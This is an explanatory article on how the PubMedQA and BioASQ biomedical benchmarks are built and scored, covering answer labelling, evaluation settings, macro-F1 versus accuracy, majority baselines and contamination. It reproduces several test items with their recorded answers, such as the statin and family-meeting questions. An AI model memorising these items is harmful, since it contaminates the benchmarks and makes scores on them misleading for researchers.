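# PubMedQA, BioASQ and the testing of language models on medical research questions

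## What the benchmarks ask and how answers are scored

PubMedQA and BioASQ are benchmarks, or sets of test questions, about biomedical research. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run their models on benchmarks and publish the scores. PubMedQA, from 2019, takes its questions from the titles of published studies, and a model must answer each one yes, no or maybe. BioASQ is a yearly challenge in which biomedical experts write new questions and attach the evidence that answers them. Both benchmarks draw on PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free database of biomedical literature.

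PubMed holds citations and abstracts but no full articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations*. An abstract is the short summary at the head of a paper, and a structured abstract divides that summary into labelled parts, such as objective, methods, results and conclusion. The format dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s and was originally meant to help health professionals pick out relevant and methodologically valid articles, according to the library's *Structured Abstracts*. The library sorts the labels that journals use into five categories (background, objective, methods, results, conclusions), so a simple program can find the conclusion and remove it.

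Some papers have a question for a title. If such a paper also has a structured abstract, it can supply a whole test item: the title is the question, the methods and results are the evidence, and the conclusion is the answer. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) counted about 760,000 PubMed articles with question titles, about 120,000 of them with structured abstracts, and built its dataset from this material. The same people wrote the question and the evidence, so the two fit each other closely. The correct answer is defined as whatever they concluded from their own study.

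### One PubMedQA item

Jin and colleagues took their example from *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?* (Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou, 2011). Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol, atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm, and bypass grafting is surgery that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. The item has four parts.

- The question is the title of the paper, word for word.
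- The context is the abstract without its conclusion. It describes 221 patients who had bypass surgery at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. After excluding 18 of them, the surgeons looked back through the records and compared 77 patients who had taken statins before the operation with 126 who had not. Atrial fibrillation followed in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the other group, with p = 0.005 (if statins made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 200 studies).
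- The long answer is the conclusion that Jin and colleagues removed from the abstract: statin therapy before surgery "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation afterwards.
- The answer is yes. Human annotators supplied this label.

The one-word label leaves out the conclusion's "seems to", and it reflects only one study. The wider evidence on whether statins prevent this complication is mixed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation*, pooled 18 randomised trials with 3,995 participants and found a clearly lower risk with statins (relative risk 0.69), though only among bypass patients. *Preoperative statin therapy for adults undergoing cardiac surgery* (2024), a review from the evidence-synthesis organisation Cochrane, covered heart surgery in general and left out trials without a registered protocol. Its eight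 trials, with 5,592 participants, gave a relative risk of 0.87, with a confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.05, which includes no effect. A retrospective study of 627 bypass patients, *The Effect of Statins on Bleeding in Isolated Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, again found statins protective.

A cardiologist with the Cochrane review in mind could reasonably answer no or maybe, and would be marked wrong. That scoring is fair enough if the task is to work out what Sakamoto and colleagues found, but much less fair if the task is to know whether the drug works. Which task a model faces depends on what the tester lets it read.

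### BioASQ and the exam-based sets

*Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourteenth edition of BioASQ, which began in 2012. Its questions are yes/no, factoid (the answer is a single name, such as a gene or disease), list (a set of names) or summary. Every question has an ideal answer, a paragraph of prose, and all but the summary questions also have an exact answer, such as "yes" or the name of the gene. Experts mark the passages that support the answer, known as gold snippets. Systems answer once without the experts' material and once with it. The 2026 edition had 5,729 older questions for training and 280 new ones for testing, of which 65 were yes/no questions. The yes/no questions most resemble PubMedQA's, although BioASQ has no "maybe", and testers of language models often use them alone.

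The questions in both benchmarks are about what published research has found, whereas exam-based sets test what a trainee doctor ought to know. Di Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected one such set, MedQA, from professional medical board exams. *MedMCQA* (2022) introduced another, with 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and practice tests for them.

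### What the model gets to read

In the reasoning-required setting, which is the official PubMedQA test, a model sees the question and the context but not the conclusion. Some items need less reasoning than the name suggests. The statin abstract already describes atrial fibrillation as "significantly lower" in the statin group, so a model can match "lower" with the title's "reduce" without weighing the percentages or the p-value. Jin and colleagues examined 200 of their labelled questions and found that the abstract described its numbers in words like this in 75.5% of cases. In 21.0%, it gave only the numbers, which a model has to interpret for itself.

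In the reasoning-free setting, the model's input includes the authors' conclusion. This usually states the answer outright, so the model only has to classify it as yes, no or maybe. Jin and colleagues used this setting mainly to have a model label more questions for training.

The closed-book setting supplies only the question, without the abstract, so an ordinary model has to rely on what it retained from training. Developers of systems that search the literature before answering use the same questions without abstracts to test whether the system can find the evidence itself. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) and *MedCite* (2025) both do this. They mark the altered dataset with an asterisk after its name, which is easy to miss in a table of results even though the test is very different.

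Some titles hardly make sense as questions without their abstracts. One sample question in *MedCite* is "Is anorectal endosonography valuable?", and the recorded answer is yes, but the question doesn't specify what the procedure is valuable for or what it is compared with. Readers of the original paper had the abstract directly below the title. The BioASQ sample beside it, "Is medical hydrology the same as Spa?", makes sense by itself, as expected of a question that an expert wrote to stand alone.

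*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), a Google paper, classes PubMedQA as "closed domain" because the answer has to come from the abstract that the tester supplies. The term is easy to confuse with "closed-book", which means nearly the opposite, that the model answers without any supplied text.

### Accuracy, the majority baseline and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the recorded one. It depends heavily on how the answers are distributed. Of PubMedQA's 1,000 expert-labelled questions, 55.2% have the answer yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe. The test uses 500 of these questions, and the answer to 276 of them (also 55.2%) is yes. A program that always answers yes therefore gets 55.2% accuracy without reading anything. The score for always giving the most common answer is called the majority baseline.

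Macro-F1 is a measure that such a program cannot do well on. The calculation treats each possible answer as a class and starts from two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true yes questions that the model found. F1 combines them, and comes out low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for yes, no and maybe, so the rare maybe class counts as much as the common yes class. A program that always answers yes has an F1 of zero for both no and maybe, so its macro-F1 is one third of its F1 for yes.

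| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 55.2% | 100% | 71.1% |
| no | no such answers, counted as 0 | 0% | 0% |
| maybe | no such answers, counted as 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 (average) | | | 23.7% |

Accuracy and macro-F1 can also differ widely for a model that is good at the task. With the class shares above, a model that answers every yes and no question correctly but also answers "yes" to every maybe question has an accuracy of 89.0% and a macro-F1 of only about 63.6%. A reader who saw only the accuracy would not learn that the model cannot recognise an inconclusive study.

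On the official PubMedQA leaderboard, GPT-3.5 + Z-Code++, a Microsoft entry from January 2023, has an accuracy of 79.6% and a macro-F1 of 55.8%. The single human annotator on the same list has 78.0% and 72.2%. The model's slightly higher accuracy and much lower macro-F1 are consistent with it almost never getting a "maybe" question right. Of the 25 entries on the leaderboard, 22 report only accuracy, so readers can't check them for the same pattern.

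The baseline also matters when comparing scores across benchmarks. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the Google paper, reported that Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA and 79.0% on PubMedQA. The MedQA questions had four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%, while always answering yes on PubMedQA earns 55.2%. Measured from those baselines, Flan-PaLM covered about 57% of the distance to a perfect score on MedQA and about 53% on PubMedQA, so its higher raw score on PubMedQA doesn't show that it was better at research questions than at exam questions.

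BioASQ uses macro-F1 for its yes/no questions too, averaged over two classes instead of three. Other question types have their own measures, and experts grade the ideal answers by hand. Each of the four test rounds of 2026 had only 11 to 21 yes/no questions. In a round of 11, one mistake lowers accuracy by nine percentage points.

All of these measures depend on the recorded answers being correct and the questions being new to the model. Three problems can undermine these conditions, and they need separate names because they require different remedies.

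- Label noise means recorded answers that are wrong, as if someone had entered "no" for the statin paper.
- Ambiguity means questions for which competent readers can defend more than one answer. Jin and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, "maybe" would fit most research questions, and they told annotators to choose yes or no where the paper's results pointed that way.
- Contamination means that test material was present in the data on which a model trained. The abstracts behind PubMedQA, conclusions included, are free for anyone to read on PubMed.

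A model that scores 80% on PubMedQA with the abstract supplied has matched the recorded answer on 400 of 500 questions. Answering "yes" to every question would match 276. The score alone does not show whether the model read the results sections well, relied on phrases like "significantly lower", or had seen the papers in training. Some of its 100 errors may also be answers that a careful physician would defend.

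## How PubMedQA was built from abstracts

In 2019, expert-labelled biomedical question sets were small. BioASQ, the largest, had 2,747 training questions that year, and Jin and colleagues considered most of them simple factual ones. Other research groups had generated much bigger sets automatically, for example by removing a gene or drug name from a research article and asking for the missing word, but a model can often answer these questions by finding the right phrase in the text. Jin and colleagues wanted questions that need some reasoning about results.

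Some papers have a question as their title. Jin and colleagues thought it would be extremely hard for a model to write the conclusion from the rest of the abstract, because authors word their conclusions in so many ways. About half of the question titles could be answered in one word, so they reduced the task to yes, no or maybe. Developers can still use the conclusion, called the long answer, in training.

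### From 760,000 titles to 1,000 questions

Requiring a structured abstract as well as a question title removed about five in six candidates. Jin and colleagues then drew articles at random from the rest and judged by hand whether each title could be answered yes, no or maybe.

| Stage | Articles |
|---|---|
| Question as a title | about 760,000 |
| Structured abstract as well | about 120,000 |
| Titles screened by hand | 2,173 |
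| Rejected as not answerable by yes, no or maybe | 1,091 |
| Passed the screening | 1,082 |
| Kept in PQA-L, the expert-labelled part | 1,000 |

Some of the rejected titles were open questions, such as one about testing for the HER2 protein in bladder cancer that ended "What Is Missing for a Better Therapeutic Approach?" Others offered a choice, such as "Otolaryngology externships and the match: Productive or futile?", which cannot sensibly be answered with yes.

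Jin and colleagues write that more than half of PubMed's question titles suit a yes, no or maybe answer, though the share in their own screening was 49.8%. They give far lower shares for general question sets. The figure is 1% for Natural Questions, which Google researchers built from real search queries, and 6% for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one passage.

### How two annotators settled each label

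Both annotators were M.D. candidates, so "expert-labelled" means labelled by medical students rather than practising physicians. They followed the same sequence of steps for each article.

1. Draw an article at random and discard it if the title is not answerable by yes, no or maybe.
2. Annotator 1 reads the question, the context and the long answer, and picks a label.
3. Annotator 2 reads only the question and the context, and picks a label.
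4. If the two labels match, that label becomes the recorded answer.
5. If they differ, the annotators discuss the item until they agree. If they cannot agree, they discard it.

Annotator 1 worked in the reasoning-free setting, which required little more than summarising the conclusion in one word, and annotator 2 worked in the reasoning-required setting. Jin and colleagues stored both annotators' first answers alongside the final label. The 78.0% human accuracy on the leaderboard comes from comparing annotator 2's answers with the final labels.

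The procedure does not catch a mistake that both annotators make, and no step checks that the context is enough to reach the answer. When annotator 2 misjudged an item and then accepted annotator 1's label, the item stayed in the dataset, even though a medical student had failed to work out the answer from the text that models receive. Jin and colleagues do not say whether annotator 2 could read the conclusion during the discussion. If so, many disagreements probably ended with annotator 2 deferring to it.

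Discarding unresolved items removes some of the most ambiguous questions, so the benchmark is a little cleaner than the literature it came from. Jin and colleagues don't report how many items they discarded, but there were probably few. 1,082 titles passed screening and 1,000 ended up in PQA-L, so if the screening covered every title they drew, at most 82 items were discarded as unresolved. Some of the 82 may have been surplus instead.

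Jin and colleagues then split the 1,000 questions into two halves. One half is for developing models by ten-fold cross-validation, in which developers train a model on 450 questions and check it on the other 50, ten times, with a different 50 held out each time. The other half is the test set, which is the same in all ten rounds. Some copies of the dataset present all 1,000 questions as the test set, which has caused confusion. According to Jin and colleagues, the split was random, but each half contains exactly 276 questions whose answer is yes. An exact match would happen by chance about one time in twenty, so they may have balanced the labels deliberately.

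### The criteria for yes, no and maybe

Jin and colleagues wrote criteria that tie each answer to the results of the one paper. Almost any medical claim fails for some patients, so if annotators had answered "maybe" for that reason, a program could have been right by always answering "maybe".

- **Yes** applies if the paper's experiments and results indicate it. For a question like "Do patients benefit from drug X?", a significant difference between the treated group and the control group is enough.
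- **No** applies if there is no such difference.
- **Maybe** applies in two situations. Either the paper discusses conditions under which the answer is yes and others under which it is no, or the question asks about several things at once (several diseases, say) and the answer is yes for some and no for others.

By strict logic, a question about several diseases always has a yes or no answer. If a drug helps with disease A but not disease B, the answer to "Does it help with A and B?" is no. Jin and colleagues did not apply this rule, so that the label could express uncertainty.

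The criteria for "maybe" cover mixed results but do not mention weak evidence, such as a study too small to settle the question. A small trial that finds no significant difference therefore gets a "no", just like a large trial that all but rules out an effect. The criteria also don't account for study design. One PubMedQA question from Jin and colleagues is whether fainting in the bath is a form of water-induced hives in infants, and the evidence is a series of eight babies.

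Three items show how the criteria work in practice. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), the paper on Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, includes two of them in full as worked examples for the model.

**Family meetings for caregivers (recorded answer: no).** The question is whether a programme of family meetings prevents depression and anxiety in people who care for a relative with dementia. The researchers randomly assigned 192 caregivers to the meetings or to usual care. Within a year, 72 of them had developed a depressive or anxiety disorder. The rate did not differ significantly between the two groups (adjusted rate ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.38), so the answer is no.

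But that interval is wide enough to be compatible with the meetings cutting the rate by nearly a third or raising it by more than a third. The researchers wrote that the study "did not demonstrate preventive effects" and suggested trying a more concentrated version of the programme. A careful reader might therefore prefer "maybe". The developers of Med-PaLM 2 told their model to answer "maybe" if the evidence "does not support a definitive answer", such as when the findings differ between conditions. This instruction is broader than the annotators' criteria, and a model that follows it strictly could lose marks on questions about trials like this one.

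**Follow-up after an abnormal smear test (recorded answer: no).** The title is "Do follow-up recommendations for abnormal Papanicolaou smears influence patient adherence?" The study covered 243 women whose clinics had recommended either a colposcopy (a closer examination of the cervix) or a repeat smear. Of these women, 56.0% followed the recommendation, and adherence did not differ significantly between the two recommendations (odds ratio 1.40, confidence interval 0.80 to 2.46). If the question is whether the type of examination matters, the answer under the criteria is no.

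However, up to three reminders "substantially improved" adherence. A reader who counts reminders as part of the follow-up recommendation could reasonably answer yes or maybe. The abstract's conclusion clarifies the intended meaning by contrasting reminders with the choice of procedure, but the official test leaves the conclusion out of the model's input.

**Counting follicles before fertility treatment (recorded answer: maybe).** The title asks whether a count of antral follicles, small fluid-filled sacs in the ovaries, predicts the outcome of in vitro fertilisation better than age and FSH, a hormone doctors measure for the same purpose. Among 224 patients, the clinical pregnancy rate was 51% for those with more than six follicles and 19% for the rest. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age and FSH, and they concluded that the follicle count was the better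 predictor.

The answer looks like "yes" by the written criteria. The best argument for "maybe" is that age and FSH also predicted cancelled treatment cycles, so the follicle count was not the only useful measure. Annotator 1 could see the conclusion, so they must have either chosen "maybe" despite it or agreed to "maybe" in the discussion. All twelve language models in the main comparison of *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) answered "yes".

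Nananukul and Kejriwal also noticed that many of the PubMedQA questions that every model missed depend on whether a qualified finding counts as yes or maybe. The written criteria cover results that differ between conditions, but not results stated cautiously. The statin item is labeled yes although its authors wrote "seems to reduce", so the annotators disregarded the hedge in at least that case.

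### The two larger subsets

The 450 questions available for training in each round were too few for the models of 2019. BioBERT, a language model already trained on biomedical articles, reached only 57.0% accuracy after Jin and colleagues trained it further on these questions alone. This was less than two points above the majority baseline. To provide more training material, they built two larger subsets without human labels.

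| | PQA-L | PQA-U | PQA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 61,249 | 211,269 |
| Origin | question titles | question titles | statement titles, reworded |
| Source of the labels | two annotators | no labels | a rule about negation |
| Yes | 55.2% | – | 92.8% |
| No | 33.8% | – | 7.2% |
| Maybe | 11.0% | – | 0% |
| Average context, in words | 239 | 237 | 238 |
| Average long answer, in words | 43 | 46 | 41 |

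**PQA-U** (U for unlabelled) comes from the same pool of about 120,000 articles as PQA-L. Screening all of them by hand would have taken too long, so Jin and colleagues wrote a simple filter. It removes questions that start with words such as "what" or "which" and questions that involve choosing between several things. Its results matched annotator 1's judgements in over 93% of cases. At that rate, the filter could have misjudged up to about 8,000 of the 120,000 titles, either by keeping an unanswerable question or by dropping a good one. The overall proportion looks right, though, because PQA-L and PQA-U together contain about 52% of the pool, close to the 49.8% that passed the hand screening.

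Jin and colleagues trained a model to label these questions from the abstracts' conclusions. They kept only its most confident labels, in the same proportions of yes, no and maybe as in PQA-L.

**PQA-A** (A for artificial) instead starts from titles that state a finding. Jin and colleagues used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to find titles in which a noun phrase comes before a present-tense verb. As with the other subsets, each article also needed a structured abstract with a conclusion. Simple rules then turned each title into a question by moving "is" or "are" to the front, or by adding "do" or "does".

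One of the paper's examples is the title "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome" (an inherited heart condition). Adding "Do" at the front turns the title into a question, and the answer is yes because the verb isn't negated. Another title reports that liver grafts from selected older donors "do not have" significantly more of a certain kind of injury. Here the rule is to drop the "not", ask whether they do have more, and record the answer as no.

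The label nearly always matches the title, even when the title has a negative meaning without a grammatical negation. For example, "X fails to improve Y" becomes "Does X fail to improve Y?", and yes is the correct answer. The label may still not match the evidence, because titles can make stronger claims than their abstracts and no human compared the two.

The larger weakness of PQA-A is that its answers are unbalanced, with 92.8% "yes" and none "maybe", so a model can't learn from it to recognize an inconclusive result. In PQA-L, only 55.2% of the answers are yes. The difference probably reflects how researchers choose titles. Those with a clear positive finding tend to state it in the title, while a question suits a negative or uncertain result. Jin and colleagues describe the PQA-A labels as noisy, and they used the subset only for the first stage of training, before PQA-U and then PQA-L.

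### What the questions require

Jin and colleagues also sorted their sample of 200 labelled questions by what they ask.

| Type of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does a factor influence an outcome? | 36.5% | Does ibuprofen increase perioperative blood loss during hip arthroplasty? |
| Is a therapy good or necessary? | 26.0% | Should circumcision be performed in childhood? |
| Is a statement true? | 18.0% | Sternal fracture in growing children: A rare and often overlooked fracture? |
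| Is a factor related to an outcome? | 18.0% | Can PRISM predict length of PICU stay? |

(PRISM is a score for how ill a child in intensive care is, and PICU stands for paediatric intensive care unit.) The one-word label on the circumcision question can only record which answer one paper supported. No single study can settle whether doctors should perform an operation in childhood, because that also depends on values and on the rest of the literature.

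The PubMedQA paper also sorts a sample of 200 questions by the reasoning they require. In 57.5% of them, the reader has to compare groups, such as patients who took statins and patients who did not. Another 16.5% involve subgroups within one population, such as patients of lower socioeconomic status who had more health problems than the others. In 16.0%, the reader has to interpret figures for a single group, as in the sternal fracture question, where the evidence includes a total of four children treated over two years. Because the sample is small, each of these shares could be off by several percentage points.

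According to Jin and colleagues, 96.5% of the questions require reasoning over quantities. This percentage includes every abstract that contains figures, even those that also describe the figures in words, so it overstates the share of questions that require a model to work with the figures.

Questions whose abstracts give only numbers are a better test of quantitative reasoning, and they make up about 105 of the 500 test questions if the sample is representative. Another example from the Med-PaLM 2 paper asks whether the antibiotic meropenem has equivalent concentrations in the fluid between the body's cells and in the blood plasma of critically ill patients whose blood is being filtered by a machine. The context gives median peak concentrations of 13.6 mg/L in the fluid and 40.7 mg/L in the plasma, and lowest concentrations of 2.6 and 4.9 mg/L. Only the removed conclusion describes the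 concentration in the fluid as "significantly lower". To reach the recorded answer, "no", a model has to match each number to the right fluid, compare them, and decide that a threefold difference at the peak is not equivalence.

### Which topics dominate

Librarians tag PubMed articles with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed vocabulary of topics. Jin and colleagues compared the headings of PubMedQA's articles with those of the 200,000 most recent articles in PubMed. Headings that appeared significantly more often in PubMedQA included Pregnancy Outcome, Socioeconomic Factors, Risk Assessment, Survival Analysis, Prospective Studies, Case-Control Studies and Reference Values. Most of these describe ways of studying patients rather than particular diseases. This fits the requirement that each article have a structured abstract, which favours clinical journals over those that publish laboratory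 research because structured abstracts began as a tool for health professionals.

The comparison does not show how large the imbalance is. Jin and colleagues counted a heading as over-represented if the difference had a p-value below 0.05, and with 200,000 articles on one side, even small differences can pass that threshold. In addition, their comparison group consisted of recent articles, so some of the imbalance may reflect changes in medical publishing over time.

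Nearly all of the questions concern human studies. One exception, from Jin and colleagues, is about the lace plant, a water plant that makes holes in its own leaves by killing some of its cells. The question is whether mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, play a role in this process, and the recorded answer is yes.

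## How experts write BioASQ questions

Jin and colleagues took PubMedQA's questions from the titles of published papers. BioASQ's organisers, at the Demokritos research centre in Athens, instead have experts write new questions every year. In *BioASQ-QA*, Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023) count 21 contributors since 2012, seven of whom have been the most active. The experts hold positions in European universities, hospitals and research institutes. Their specialities range from psychiatry and cardiovascular pharmacology to protein evolution, so BioASQ includes laboratory biology, which PubMedQA largely lacks.

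Because so few experts write questions regularly, a system trained on old questions can learn their interests and phrasing. *Overview of BioASQ 2022* (2022) therefore gives separate scores for an extra batch of questions from new experts. In 2026, new experts wrote 64% of the questions. Nentidis and colleagues suggest this may be one reason systems were worse than in 2025 at finding the articles the experts considered relevant.

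### From a question to a reference answer

An expert starts with something they needed to know in their own work and turns it into one of four types of question. The 2026 edition had similar numbers of each.

| Type | Exact answer | Example | Training questions, 2026 | Test questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | yes or no | Is levosimendan effective for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis? | 1,541 | 65 |
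| Factoid | one name, number or short phrase | Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis? | 1,695 | 71 |
| List | a set of names | Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors? | 1,130 | 71 |
| Summary | none | How does dabigatran therapy affect aPTT in patients with atrial fibrillation? | 1,363 | 73 |
| Total | | | 5,729 | 280 |

(Raf kinases are enzymes that help control cell growth. Dabigatran is a blood thinner, and aPTT is a measure of how fast blood clots.)

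Krithara and colleagues illustrate the writing procedure with the question "Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites?" CpG islands are stretches of DNA where the base C is followed by G unusually often. A transcription start site is the point where a cell begins to copy a gene.

1. The expert writes the question so that it makes sense by itself. It should be one for which PubMed searches return between 10 and 60 articles. Experts avoid controversial questions and those without a clear answer in the literature.
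2. The expert chooses search terms and queries PubMed. Here, the terms would include "CpG island" and "transcription start site", and perhaps the synonym "transcription initiation site".
3. From the results, the expert selects enough articles to answer the question.
4. In those articles, the expert marks every passage that answers the question fully or in part, even if several passages say the same thing. A passage is one or more whole sentences. These passages are the gold snippets.
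5. If the material is not sufficient, the expert searches again. If the question still can't be answered adequately, the expert discards it.
6. The expert writes the exact answer and then the ideal answer, a paragraph for other experts in the same field. Both have to rest on the marked passages and not on personal experience.

The last rule means that a cardiologist who knows from practice that a drug works poorly must still answer yes if the selected abstracts report that it works. Since the mid-2010s, the experts have used only titles and abstracts, because few full articles were freely available.

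The gold snippets for a question are one expert's selection from the passages that could support an answer. In the first six years, the organisers gave some questions to a second expert to answer independently. The two experts searched differently and chose quite different documents and passages (the mean F1 between their choices was below 50%), but they wrote very similar ideal answers.

*Overview of BioASQ 2024* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2024) gives both answers to the question about levosimendan, a heart-failure drug, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The exact answer is "no". The ideal answer explains that the drug was no better than a placebo at maintaining breathing function in a broad population of patients, and that increased heart rate and headache were more common with the drug. By their criteria, PubMedQA's annotators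 would also have chosen "no". The ideal answer is more careful than the exact one because it names the outcome and the patients, but the yes/no score counts only the exact answer.

### Phases A, A+ and B

The organisers release the test questions in batches two weeks apart. In 2026, the batches had 80, 80, 60 and 60 questions, of which 17, 21, 11 and 16 were yes/no questions. Each batch has three phases:

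- **Phase A.** Systems receive only the questions and return up to ten relevant articles and ten snippets for each.
- **Phase A+.** During the same 24 hours, systems can also submit exact and ideal answers, based on whatever they have found themselves. The organisers added this phase in 2024.
- **Phase B.** The organisers release the experts' articles and snippets, and systems have another 24 hours to answer the same questions.

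In Phase A+, systems may search PubMed before they answer, so it is not a closed-book test. Phase B is also looser than PubMedQA's reasoning-required setting in that BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines* allow systems to use any other resource alongside the experts' material. The guidelines state that the gold material contains enough information for both answers, but that there are probably other relevant articles the experts did not list.

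### What happens to the questions afterwards

Each year's test questions join the next year's training set. The first challenge, in 2013, had 29 development questions and 282 test questions (*An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering*). The 2025 challenge had 5,389 training questions and 340 test questions (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of BioASQ 2025*), which together became the 5,729 training questions for 2026. The 280 test questions of 2026 brought the total to 6,009.

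BioASQ questions are new to systems only in the spring when the organisers release them. Developers who later test a language model on them are using questions whose answers other people have already downloaded.

The reference answers can also change after the test. Experts review the systems' submissions, add relevant articles and snippets they had missed, and extend the exact and ideal answers where a system found something valid. The organisers then calculate the official scores against the updated reference data, so the first scores they publish are preliminary.

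The additions are large. When the organisers released the 340 test questions of 2024, each had about 2.6 documents on average. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering*, later counted 6,570 different articles in the same test set, or about 19 per question. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025*, give two reasons why training questions have so many more documents than new test questions. One is these additions, and the other is that experts in the early years tried to mark every relevant article, whereas they now mark only enough to answer the question.

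Enrichment makes the scoring fairer, because a system doesn't lose marks for a correct answer that the expert overlooked. It also means the final evidence consists largely of what that year's systems found. A later system gets no credit for finding a relevant article that they all missed. A developer who gives a model the gold snippets for a 2024 question may supply several times as much evidence as the competitors had in Phase B.

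### The balance of yes and no

Tables in the yearly overviews give the number of yes/no questions but not how many have the answer yes. For some batches, the share of yes answers can be found from the accuracy of systems that answered yes to every question. *Neural Question Answering at BioASQ 5B* (2017) reports that one team did this for three of that year's five batches and called it a strong baseline, because the answers were "very skewed".

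Some systems in later years also have the accuracy and F1 that would come from answering yes every time. Based on their scores on BioASQ's *Task 6b* results page, about 69% of the answers were yes in the first batch of 2018 and 63% in the fourth. Based on the scores on the *Task 9b* page, 48% were yes in the first batch of 2021. That batch was close to even, but a single batch of this size can't show that the whole dataset had become balanced.

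To deal with the imbalance, the organisers replaced accuracy with macro-F1 as the official measure for yes/no questions in 2018. *Results of the sixth edition of the BioASQ Challenge* (Nentidis, Krithara and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect on the fourth batch. Twelve of the 15 systems in its table have an accuracy of 63.0% and a macro-F1 of 38.6%, exactly what a system would get on that batch by always answering yes. The organisers' baseline system had a lower accuracy, 48.1%, but a higher macro-F1, 47.5%. Ranking by accuracy would have put the twelve systems, which had apparently learned nothing about the questions, above a baseline that gave both answers.

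The new measure did not change the training questions, so some teams rebalanced them. *Pre-trained Language Model for Biomedical Question Answering* (2019) describes leaving out some of the training data to balance the "yes" and "no" answers. *Unsupervised Pre-training for Biomedical Question Answering* (2020) describes making additional "no" examples by pairing questions with random passages.

A model trained with that second method may learn to treat missing evidence as a negative finding, because a passage about something else gives no reason to answer either yes or no. The same team also trained on PubMedQA, but removed its "maybe" questions to match BioASQ's format, which eliminated the only examples of inconclusive results.

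### Synergy, for questions without a settled answer

The main BioASQ task is meant for questions with "widely accepted answers" (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2024, *BioASQ Synergy*). That did not suit COVID-19 in 2020, when the evidence changed from week to week. In December that year, the organisers started a separate task, Synergy, in which experts ask questions without knowing whether anyone can answer them yet.

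Synergy runs in four rounds, two weeks apart. At first, systems only look for relevant articles and snippets, and the expert who asked the question judges what they find. Once the expert thinks the material is sufficient, they mark the question as ready to answer, and systems submit answers from the next round on. The expert can later close the question if the answer is complete and unlikely to change, or create a new version. One expert first asked about the rate of mother-to-child transmission of COVID-19, then about whether the disease in the mother affects the newborn.

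Questions can stay open for a long time. One expert asked in the first round about the mechanism behind clotting disorders in COVID-19, and there was not enough material for an answer until the second run of the task, months later. For a question about complications of the nasal swab test, systems had found six by the end of the second run and two more, fainting and cardiac arrest without electrical activity, in the third.

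In the first run, experts considered 53 of 113 questions ready in the second round and 86 in the fourth. In 2026, when the topics included Cushing syndrome (a disorder of excess cortisol) and responses to cancer treatment, the four rounds produced enough material for 61 of the 63 new questions. This high share suggests that many of the questions were open only because the expert had not yet seen the literature. Readiness also depends on the systems, since a question can remain unready if none of them finds the decisive article.

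PubMedQA's "maybe" is a fixed label for one study with mixed results, and a model has to produce it as an answer. In Synergy, an expert rather than the system judges whether a question is "ready to answer" from the literature available at a certain date. Synergy therefore suits small or imprecise studies better. PubMedQA records "no" for the family-meetings trial despite its wide confidence interval, while a Synergy expert could leave the question open until a larger trial appeared.

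Synergy does not test whether a system can recognise insufficient evidence, because the experts tell the system which questions are ready to answer. In PubMedQA, a model at least loses marks for answering yes to a study with mixed results. Synergy's standards also vary between experts, and Krithara and colleagues write that they do not intend Synergy as an objective evaluation of systems.

### The two construction methods compared

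| | PubMedQA | BioASQ's main task |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | the authors of a study, in its title | an expert who wants to know the answer |
| Evidence attached | one abstract without its conclusion | passages from several abstracts, conclusions included |
| Who decides the answer | two medical students | the expert who asked |
| What "correct" means | the answer fits what this study found | the answer fits what the expert's selected passages support |
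| Mixed or unsettled evidence | "maybe", or sometimes "no" | the expert avoids or discards the question |
| Changes after release | none planned | experts enrich the reference material |

PubMedQA takes its questions from paper titles, which researchers usually chose when they already knew their results. A BioASQ expert writes the question before searching for the answer, which is closer to how someone would use a literature search tool, although the final dataset includes only the questions for which the search succeeded. BioASQ also accepts questions that offer a choice, which PubMedQA's screening rejected. The sample question in the organisers' guidelines is "Is Rheumatoid Arthritis more common in men or women?", a factoid question with the answer "Women".

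BioASQ and PubMedQA both have yes/no questions, but they provide different evidence. BioASQ's experts mark any passage that answers the question, and the best one is often the sentence stating a paper's conclusion, which PubMedQA's official test withholds. For yes/no questions, Phase B can therefore resemble PubMedQA's reasoning-free setting, which may partly explain why the best system in every 2026 batch answered all of them correctly. Unlike PubMedQA, BioASQ can also require systems to combine passages from several papers.

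In PubMedQA, the correct answer to the statin question is yes, based on one study. A BioASQ expert who searched PubMed for the same question would find reviews that disagree and, under the organisers' rules, should drop the question as controversial. An expert who found only the favourable studies would answer yes, with several papers in support instead of one.

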